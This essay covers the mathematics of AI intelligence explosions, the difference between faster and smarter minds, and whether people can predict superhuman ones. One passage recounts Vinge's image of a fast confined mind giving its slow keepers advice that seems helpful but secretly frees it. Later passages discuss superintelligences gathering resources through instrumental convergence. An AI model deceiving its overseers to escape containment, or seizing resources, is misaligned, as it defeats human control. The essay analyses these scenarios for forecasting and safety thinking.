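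Suppose progress can feed back only once a year, and each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The solution to the smooth equation dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, becomes infinite after exactly one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version is always finite, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Replacing A² with something that grows even faster makes the numbers bigger, but they stay finite. The same argument works if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length, such as a week or a second.

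Growth can produce a singularity only if generation times shrink. Shrinking doubling times are a sign of super-exponential growth, but they are not enough to produce a singularity. In the yearly example, the first round contains one doubling and the fifth contains more than ten, so the time per doubling shrinks towards zero even though the generation time stays at one year.

The mathematicians Xiaoyu Li, Zheng Gao and two colleagues reached a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) without dividing progress into steps. In their equation, A changes smoothly, but an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a deployment delay. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. In each period as long as the delay, earlier progress has already determined how much AI labour is available, so A can rise only by a finite amount in that period.

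Growth is still doubly exponential when r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r once per delay. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI workforce that had become a thousand times as efficient as it was at the start would reach about a million times its starting efficiency 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not apply to any part of the loop where improvements took effect at once, for instance because a running system could rewrite its own code.

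### Ord's theorem

A singularity is still possible if the generation time itself falls towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains they bring. A has a singularity if and only if

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

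Ord names the condition on generation times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches to finish a race. The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling no matter how many rounds finish. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before that date.

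Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 101 years and the gains add up without limit, so this loop has a singularity.

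If both loops start at A = 1, the one without a singularity passes through 2, 8 and 2,048 and reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The loop with a singularity takes more than nine years to get from 1 to 11. "Singular" describes how a curve behaves in the limit, so a singular process can be slower than a non-singular one for decades.

Ord concludes that we should expect super-exponential growth without a singularity by default. In smooth equations, such growth requires a function from a very narrow family. But when each round of the feedback loop takes time, it occurs whenever the gain per round grows faster than A and the generation time stops falling.

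### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had put a similar loop into equations four decades earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He started from the price of computing, which was then halving about every four years. He assumed that the percentage rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that once machines could do the job, money could buy artificial ones. As computing became cheaper, a given sum would buy more of these artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

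He counted time from the point where a year of spending at a high rate would buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. At that rate, the equations became infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money, this took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because the later growth depends much more on the feedback loop than on the money.

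Ord uses a simpler version. AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the research and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 and the third 0.5, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years. The twentieth doubling, which makes the chips about a million times as fast as at the start, would finish about two minutes before the end of year 4, and infinitely many more doublings would follow in those two minutes.

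Nobody could design, make and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. If no doubling can take less than three months, the successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each.

| Time | Completed doublings, no floor | Completed doublings, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Year 3.75 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3.875 | 5 | 4 |
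| Year 4 | infinitely many | 5 |
| Year 5 | undefined | 9 |

With the floor, chips are 32 times as fast at year 4 and 512 times as fast at year 5. There is no singularity at year 4 or later. From year 3.5 onwards growth is exponential again, but with four doublings a year instead of one every two years.

The two histories are identical until year 3.75, so a forecast that extrapolated the curve without a floor would have got every doubling right up to then. Six and a half weeks later it would be wrong by a factor of two, and by year 4 it would be useless.

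Ord thinks there is very likely a floor of some kind on how short the rounds of improvement can get. The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI system can redesign its surrounding software in seconds. But the quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow ones continue too. In the explosion he sketches, progress starts at its human-driven exponential rate, then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. When the rounds can get no shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as AI nears some limit on its ability.

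This sketch describes what would happen if an explosion started. Ord himself thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't start one, according to an interview with Wiblin (2026) recorded in July.

### What a vertical asymptote means for prediction

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects A to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of the singularity and remarks that few people, if any, consider it plausible. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. He thought the critical part of his own equations was the continued exponential fall in computing costs, which had so far depended on radically new technologies. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose 2026 model Li and colleagues started from, also treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

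A vertical asymptote therefore gives the latest date by which the model must have failed, but no information about what happens afterwards. With p = 2, the formula for A turns negative after the blow-up date, which is meaningless for a measure of ability. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. The sensible reading is that, on those assumptions, growth would speed up a great deal and something missing from the model would start to determine growth in less than six years.

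Something may interrupt this kind of growth long before the asymptote. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette dated a singularity in population and economic output to around 2052, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. But the growth rate of the world's population had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before that date. They attributed this early slowdown to friction and the limits of a finite world.

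Some economists make the opposite mistake and reject an equation because it has a singularity. Sandberg quotes a paper that rules out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or started from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 leads to the first problem and an exponent below 1 leads to the second, so only exponential growth is left. Sandberg replies that a model doesn't have to hold for all of history. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists use them wherever they fit. An equation with a singularity could likewise describe several years of AI progress well and then fail.

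People might also be unable to keep up with growth that has no mathematical singularity. In the Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, a chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates in his singularity would remain finite but be so extreme that the changes would appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the dangers with it. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community a hundred times as large as that of his day, and compared the result to giving humanity relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers within a single year.

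Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that such a pace will demand decisions far faster than human institutions were built to make them. The chip example with a three-month floor shows the rough scale of the problem. If a government takes two years to respond to a change, chips become twice as fast during that delay at the start, but 256 times as fast once the doubling time has reached the floor.

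## Faster thinking and better thinking: two definitions of the singularity

The growth equation describes how a quantity A rises, whether A stands for the speed of AI systems, their number or the quality of their thinking. These are very different for the people who have to live with the result. If a machine thought as they do but faster, they could record its work and read it slowly. That wouldn't help if they couldn't follow the machine's thinking at any pace.

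### Speed without level, and level without speed

Each definition needs a measure and a threshold. The measure for a singularity of speed is how many years' worth of technological change, at the pace of the past twenty years, the world gets in one calendar year. Ten years' worth per calendar year, sustained for several years, would be a reasonable threshold. The measure for a singularity of level is how well machines perform compared with the best human experts after both have done the same amount of thinking. Machines pass the threshold if they do far better than the experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

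People could reasonably choose a number other than ten or disagree about what "far better" means, but the comparison has to give both sides the same amount of thinking. Otherwise, a machine that thought exactly like an ordinary engineer, only a thousand times faster, would win a one-day contest against the best engineers because it had more time to think, and would wrongly appear to have a better mind.

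The philosopher David Chalmers separated the two in much the same way. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) assumes that a machine does not become more intelligent merely by getting faster. In a speed explosion, faster processors make the designers of processors faster. Chalmers called this "logically independent" of an intelligence explosion, and he used "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. His usage is narrower than a singularity of level because it requires the feedback loop. People could reach that level without an explosion if they built far superhuman machines by ordinary research, with no help from earlier machines.

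Faster change does not require smarter minds. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Robin Hanson modelled an economy staffed by emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. The economy in this model doubles in size within months, but it includes nobody smarter than the smartest people alive today. Smarter minds could also arise without faster change. Suppose that genetic enhancement raised human ability a little in each generation while the remaining scientific problems got harder at the same rate. After some centuries, people could be far more intelligent than anyone today, while technology changed no faster than it does now.

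Vinge plainly defined the singularity by level of intelligence rather than speed. In his 1998 replies to critics, he agreed that even very powerful nanotechnology would not bring about a singularity without superhuman minds, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. He expected the transition to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer, which he could not have done if he had defined the singularity by its speed.

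### A fast society seen from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) asks who would notice a speed-up. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants feel no change, but if they can observe the outside world, they see it slow down. If their speed rose towards a vertical asymptote, they could live through an endless future within a finite stretch of outside time. People outside would seem slower and slower to them, "but not dumber".

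A society running a thousand times faster than the outside world would go through about 2.7 years of history each outside day. Outsiders could record it and play the recording back in slow motion, but each day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch, so they would fall further and further behind. Hutter thinks their recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and they could then monitor only coarse statistical or physical properties.

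Watching recordings in slow motion is a practical way to tell faster thinking from better thinking. Hutter says that outsiders with good enough recordings could understand what was going on if the minds inside were not much more intelligent than people. If the minds were far more intelligent, even a perfect recording might leave outsiders puzzled.

Hutter also argues from information theory that such a society might come to look like random noise, because it would have good reasons to compress its data, and data compressed as far as possible looks exactly like noise. But this argument is about reading the society's messages, and people can often predict what an organisation will do without reading them, for example by counting the lorries that leave a factory. Hutter himself expects some things to be quite clear to outsiders. If the society grew by turning more and more matter into computers,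 for instance, outsiders would soon be competing with it for resources.

Speed and intelligence are not completely distinct. Many search and planning programs give better answers when they have more computing power, so a faster chess program will choose better moves in the same amount of time. Hutter considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It can reflect longer on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information per hour of thinking. At some point it has probably drawn every useful conclusion from what it knows, and more speed only lengthens its subjective wait for new information.

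### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's three forms

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity", though he thought such a mind would be very hard to contain. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year of planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually think of advice to give them that seemed helpful but led to the prisoner's freedom.

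"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-like mind running faster. Vinge admitted that he couldn't say precisely what it would be, but as an analogy he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

Extra time does not always make up for a missing ability. Yudkowsky gives a human example. Some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. If one of them were immortal and never got bored, they could use a pencil and an endless paper tape to work through every step of a program that simulated John von Neumann, and they still would not understand linear algebra.

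The dog example is less informative about fast human-like minds, though, because people, unlike dogs, build on the work of earlier generations. Yudkowsky thinks the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because there was time for one discovery to follow another. A thousand years of human thinking produced things that nobody in the eleventh century had imagined, with little or no change in human brains.

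Bostrom later divided superintelligence into three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares the three forms to ways a baker could improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

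Speed is the easiest of these to picture. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and if a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup drift towards the carpet for several hours. (From a height of one metre it would be nearer an hour and a quarter.)

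Adding more people is a poorer substitute for making one person faster than it seems. In the guide's example of looking up a fact online, one person working at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Large organisations are often slower than their members. Hutter grants that ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but sees no clear sign that involving more people in a decision makes it more intelligent.

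Bostrom's quality form corresponds to a singularity of level, while his speed and collective forms could produce a singularity of speed without raising the level. But he thinks each form could eventually create the others, so in the long run they can do the same things. Fast human-like minds, for example, might spend their extra centuries designing better minds. Chalmers similarly argues that copying a brain more accurately does not make it smarter, but emulations on fast hardware might find a method that does. Forethought imagines an AI spending the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. In any ordinary sense, the result would be a better mathematician. A great deal of speed may therefore cause a rise in level.

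### When thinking has to wait for experiments

A thousandfold speed-up in thinking does not make the world change a thousand times faster, because some steps still take as long as before. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine spent on thinking and one on physical experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to 3.3 days, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about 9.9 times faster.

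In general, if a share w of the work runs at the old pace and the rest becomes s times faster, the new duration is w + (1 − w)/s of the old one, and the overall speed-up is 1 divided by that. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With w at one tenth, even infinitely fast thinking would give only a tenfold speed-up. With s at 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on w:

| Share of the work that is experiment | Overall speed-up |
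|---|---|
| One half | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 9.9 |
| One hundredth | 91 |
| None | 1,000 |

Fields differ widely in this share. Yudkowsky contrasts theoretical mathematics, which is limited almost entirely by how fast people think, with astronomy, where astronomers who thought twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". As evidence about the fields in between, he notes that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main constraint, as it is in high-energy physics, they would run it around the clock.

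The calculation also assumes that w stays constant. Researchers who think quickly could plan their experiments better, run several at once or build faster instruments, and investors would have good reason to fund faster instruments once slow ones were holding back the research. If the researchers in the ten-year project needed only half as many experiments, the speed-up would double to almost 20. But building instruments also takes time, and Yudkowsky allows that this delay might prevent an explosion over very short periods.

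Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, which faster thinking cannot do. The simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) give some idea of how much. On an easy task, a simulated superintelligent agent needed 12 steps and was 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary agent. When most of the possible hypotheses were useless, it needed 13 steps but was 7.5 times as fast, only because the ordinary agent wasted so much more time on bad hypotheses. These are toy agents, and the multipliers depend on the set-up. But they illustrate a real tension, because better judgement saves the most time on hard problems with many bad hypotheses, and in the physical world those problems also require slow tests.

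### Four cases

People often use "the singularity" for cases that the two definitions classify differently. The last column lists the kinds of unpredictability that follow from each case without further assumptions about how well people can understand better minds.

| Case | Singularity of speed? | Singularity of level? | Unpredictability that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like minds run 1,000 times faster | Yes, if little of the work has to wait | No | Shorter horizon, late institutions |
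| Superhuman minds arrive over a century | No | Yes | None |
| One jump in ability, then steady progress | No | Yes, if the jump is large enough | Unknown date, late institutions for a while |
| Fast and superhuman together | Yes | Yes | Shorter horizon, unknown date, late institutions |

If human-like minds ran a thousand times faster, the pace of change would depend mostly on how much of their work was waiting for experiments. If experiments made up a tenth of the work and couldn't be sped up, the world would get 9.9 years of change per year. That is just below a threshold of ten, but the difference wouldn't matter to people living through it. A forecast that once stayed useful for five years would last about six months, and a government that takes two years to respond would face some 20 years' worth of change. But the minds would still want and fear roughly what people do, so psychology,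 economics and history would still apply to them, and forecasters should keep some skill.

If superhuman minds arrive over a century, everybody has time. A two-year delay is a small part of a century, and forecasters can check their methods against each new generation of machines. People might disagree about the year in which machines became "well above" human because the phrase is vague, just as they disagree about when a child becomes tall. Anyone who says the future would be unpredictable even in this case must argue from the quality of the minds alone.

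A single jump is a more awkward case. Suppose one discovery takes machines from about human level to far above it in a month, after which technology keeps improving at its old rate. Change would be extremely fast that month, but it wouldn't count as a singularity of speed, which has to last for years. Forecasters would probably miss the date, since it depends on a discovery nobody has made, and institutions would have no gradual build-up to warn them. Both problems would then fade, because steady progress would allow institutions to catch up and forecasters to build a new record of how often things happen.

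Chalmers gives a version of the fourth case. Every two years of machine time, the machines produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The rounds shorten as in Ord's chip example, so infinitely many fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite value. But speed grows much faster than intelligence. After ten rounds, a day and a half before the end of year four, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as one possible mark of superintelligence, which takes 49 rounds to reach. The 49th would end less than a millionth of a second before the end of year four.

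With the three-month floor from the chip example, the same 49 rounds take 15 years. Thinking would be 16 times as fast before the end of year four, but superintelligence would come more than a decade later. Until then, people would be dealing with a singularity of speed, and their plans for superintelligence might not suit that situation. The date of superintelligence would also be hard to predict, since gains of 8 percent a round instead of 10 would delay it by about three years.

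### Why there is no agreed scale for level

All of this arithmetic depends on "10 percent more intelligent" meaning something. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as far surpassing the roughly median person across a broad range of tasks. A machine slightly better than the best specialist in every field would arguably meet the second definition but fall far short of the first.

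One candidate for a formal scale of intelligence is the Legg–Hutter score, which both Hutter and *From AGI to ASI* use. It measures an agent's expected success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more, and runs from zero to one. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Because the scale has a maximum, intelligence measured this way cannot become infinite. Nobody knows how close people already are to that maximum. Hutter doubts that they are close but says he can't rule it out.

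Hutter uses chess to show that whether a singularity appears can depend on how ability is measured. If perfect play scores 1 and a program improves steadily until it gets there, its score rises smoothly and then stops. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − score), a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, 0.999 becomes 1,000, and perfect play becomes infinite. The second scale produces a mathematical singularity, even though the program's play is the same. He finds the original scale more sensible, but concedes that a tiny lead might be decisive in a contest between near-perfect minds.

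Experts disagree about what a ranking of intelligence should measure. As Ord notes, most AI tests measure what a system can do, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system that had practised everything could rank first for what it can do and low for how efficiently it learns. Chalmers avoids the dispute by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of it, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that tends to rise with the first. This is sensible, but it replaces a single level of intelligence with a separate level for each ability, so machines might be far better than people at science and no better at making themselves or anyone else happy.

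Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to decide how far apart the ranks are. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, it is correct to call its progress linear, because its rating rises by the same amount each year, but it is also correct to call it exponential, because its odds against a fixed opponent are multiplied by about 1.8 each year.

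Whether growth counts as super-exponential depends on the measure. If a score starts at 10 and squares every year, it grows super-exponentially, but its number of zeros goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. The choice of measure matters much less for whether growth is singular. If the score passes every number before some date, so does its number of zeros. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does.

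The exceptions are measures with a ceiling. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99 percent reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9 percent reliable. A system that never fails is 100 percent reliable, and its average time between failures is infinite, by the same formula as in Hutter's chess example. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that comes from the way something is measured. He thinks the same could happen with a well-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" reported by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of computer tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, however long, but a system could achieve it while still lacking creativity or learning slowly.

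Measuring speed largely avoids the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. If systems that would have taken ten years to develop arrive in one year, in the same order, then progress has become ten times faster on every scale. People can check this by comparing dates, without deciding how much better each system is than the last.

### Explosions of efficiency

Because level is hard to measure, many recent models of an intelligence explosion leave it out. In the models Ord discusses, AI can already do research as well as a person, and more efficient software increases the number of artificial researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord says this is really an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". In Bostrom's terms, it produces a collective superintelligence.

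Ord regards these models as roughly a lower bound on what might happen, since the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that would speed progress more. But a lower bound on the pace of progress doesn't guarantee that machines will reach any particular level of ability. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that in fields without such checks, performance might stop improving no matter how much computing power a system had. Machines could then become more efficient without limit and still be worse than people at some kinds of work.

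Ord therefore thinks that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is missing. Anders Sandberg had already complained in 2010, in a remark Yudkowsky quoted, that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Sandberg thought this might be the hardest problem in the field, because solving it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least some way to put bounds on what they could do.

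## Can people predict minds more capable than their own?

Sandberg hoped that people could at least put bounds on what superhuman minds would do. There is an argument that they can't even do that, and it depends only on level. If it works, it works even when superhuman minds take a century to arrive:

1. To predict what an agent will choose, a person must reason at least as well as the agent does.
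2. People could not reason as well as a superhuman mind.
3. Superhuman minds would decide most of what happens after they appear.
4. So people cannot predict what happens after they appear.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about boosting intelligence by linking a brain to computerised data, but he never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the treatment. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling that he once tried something similar and got a rejection letter from the editor John Campbell that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to decide exactly what the characters say and do, and only a superhuman writer could do that for a superhuman character.

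Vinge later applied the same idea to the whole future. *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) reproduces a 1995 interview in which Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge's favourite illustration compared Mark Twain with a goldfish. In a 1997 interview, quoted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that if a time machine brought Twain to that year, somebody could explain to him in a day or two how the world worked, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought past technical progress had left people in Twain's position, and that the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's.

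Vinge's comparison identifies a real difference between Twain, who lacks information, and the goldfish, which lacks the ability to use it. But it is about explaining a world to somebody who is already in it, not about predicting that world. Twain could have understood 1997 and still had no chance of predicting it from 1897. The comparison also assumes that superhuman minds would be as far above people as people are above goldfish. Explanations would fail if the gap were of that kind, but Vinge's comparison gives no reason to think it would be.

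Prediction can also succeed without understanding. In his posts with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney replaces the goldfish in the analogy with insects. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand people. He thought it better to ask whether the model of the world built into their instincts works as well on people as on everything else, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, and some of the people who approach them are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people without predicting anything else that people do. Finney concluded that people might likewise make some simple, correct predictions about how superhuman minds would behave.

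Finney's examples, though, are all species that survived. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed over the North American plains in the trillions, but nobody has seen one alive since 1902. It probably died out because settlers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs, and its instincts had not prepared it for farming. Insects also acquired their useful instincts over very many generations, as individuals with worse instincts died. People facing a superhuman mind for the first time would not have been through that selection. Finney's reply therefore shows that a weak model can be good enough for everyday dealings, but such a model does not predict the rare action that matters most, one the weaker creature has no concept of.

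### Chess, where the result is easier to predict than the moves

Chess provides a proof of the claim that predicting a mind requires reasoning as well as it does. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So people who play worse than Deep Blue can't know all its moves in advance. Its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves to build a machine that played better than they did.

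The proof is sound, but it applies only to people predicting exact moves without machine help. Someone who is no good at chess could usually predict a chess program's moves by running a faster copy of it. The proof also doesn't apply to very simple games. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses properly can draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky uses the chess case to explain what remains predictable. Suppose an amateur watches Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. The amateur can only guess the best move an amateur can see, so the guess in any position is the same whichever player is to move. But because the amateur believes Kasparov is stronger, they can still predict that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as a win for him. A loss or a draw would be evidence against that belief. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven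 to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can't predict each turn but knows the car will end up at the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind. As people come to think a program is more intelligent, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a person who knows only the rules can give each one a probability of 5 percent. Those forecasts will be well calibrated, because Deep Blue will play one of the 20 moves, but they have no skill. The same person can give Deep Blue a 99 percent chance of beating a beginner. If it wins, that forecast has a Brier score, a measure of error used in weather forecasting, of 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a coin-flip guess.

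*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue to explain how someone could know where a series of choices leads without knowing the choices. At each turn, a person writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. In any single position, the person has the same expectations about both machines' next move, but they should expect very different games from the two.

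Suppose that at every turn the person assigns a total probability of 5 percent to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue will then get through a 40-move game without a blunder only about 13 percent of the time (0.95^40). Deep Blue will hardly ever blunder, since the 5 percent reflects the person's inability to tell which moves are blunders rather than how often Deep Blue makes them. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked terrible to the person, they should suspect that they missed its strengths, and become more confident that Deep Blue will win. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

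An amateur playing chess against Kasparov can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict his moves. Equal reasoning is therefore needed to predict particular choices, but not results. The result is easy to predict in this case because the amateur knows what Kasparov is trying to do, knows from his record that he is good at it, and knows that the game has only two players, one of them clearly weaker. If two superhuman minds wanted incompatible things, people would have little idea which would prevail, like an amateur watching two world champions play.

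### Predicting from what a mind wants

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom suggested how people could work out the goals of superhuman minds. He accepted that such minds would shape the future, but argued that this could make it easier to predict. The more powerful the minds are, the more closely the world will come to fit their values. People would create these minds, or become them, and so could influence those values. A forecaster could make a fairly short list of the values that influential people will probably hold when someone builds the first superintelligence. Whichever value prevailed, the world would tend to settle into the state that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because events, once on a track toward one of these states, would follow it to the end.

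Bostrom admitted that knowing a superintelligence's goal might not tell people much about the future it would create. Even if they knew that it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, they could find it very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most, and they might have no idea what it would be like to live in such a universe. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

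A worse problem is where the values come from. Bostrom said that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He could imagine one that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, but not why anybody would choose to build it. By his 2014 book, he treated giving a machine the values its makers intend as a hard, unsolved problem. If makers can easily fail at this, forecasts based on what they want could be wrong without warning. The track hypothesis also works best if a single mind, or a group that agrees, ends up in charge. For a world with several independent minds, Bostrom suggested that economics might predict some of their behaviour if they were rational.

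People can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine. It has metal pipes, which suggest that the builders needed something hard that would keep its shape, and superconducting cables, which suggest that they wanted to move electricity without wasting it. The finders could conclude that intelligent beings had built the machine even if they had no idea what it was for. The general principle, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as energy and materials. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread into space fits this pattern. He predicts that it would collect matter and energy, which is important to know, but not what it would do with them.

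Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would decide most of what happens. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, or be able to. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superhuman machines occupied a niche that people don't, large parts of human life would stay as predictable as before.

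Vinge found this plausible. He suggested that the superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible, although "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth with everybody else. But Nielsen's reply assumes that the machines would want little of what people want, so it depends on a forecast of their goals as much as Bostrom's does. Instrumental convergence suggests that most minds would have some use for energy and materials. This is the safest general forecast about the machines' goals, and it counts against Nielsen's reply.

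### Is there a ceiling on what people can understand?

Hanson disputed the ranking behind the goldfish comparison. Vinge had ranked creatures by intelligence and assumed that each one is baffled by anything well above it. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and have general language to do it with. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems and narrow ones. A very simple computer, given enough memory, can run any program that a much better computer can run, only more slowly. Hanson thought that people were general in this sense, as any superhuman mind would be. In an earlier post, *Incomprehensible Minds*, he wrote that people are slow and have unreliable memories, but that with "enough of us and enough time" they could understand just about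 anything important.

He also denied that one person's limits are humanity's limits. Groups already manage systems that no single member fully understands. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the same debate, had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. People still build 747s and know to within minutes when most of them will land.

The qualifier "only more slowly" matters a great deal for prediction, though, because people who followed a much faster machine step by step would fall further and further behind, like the outsiders who record Hutter's fast society. A team could share the work, but only where one step doesn't depend on the one before. Following the steps also may not bring understanding. In Yudkowsky's example, an immortal simulates von Neumann with a paper tape and never learns linear algebra. Hanson has a good case that people could come to grasp the general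 nature of a superhuman mind, but he doesn't show that they could predict what it decides before anybody has caught up.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He had begun to find a less extreme picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no larger than that of a human mind. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their heads, and a superhuman might be like a person with extraordinarily good hunches, produced by an enormous amount of unconscious thinking. It would be fairly easy to talk to, but it might be no easier to predict, since it would make most of its decisions on hunches that it might not be able to explain.

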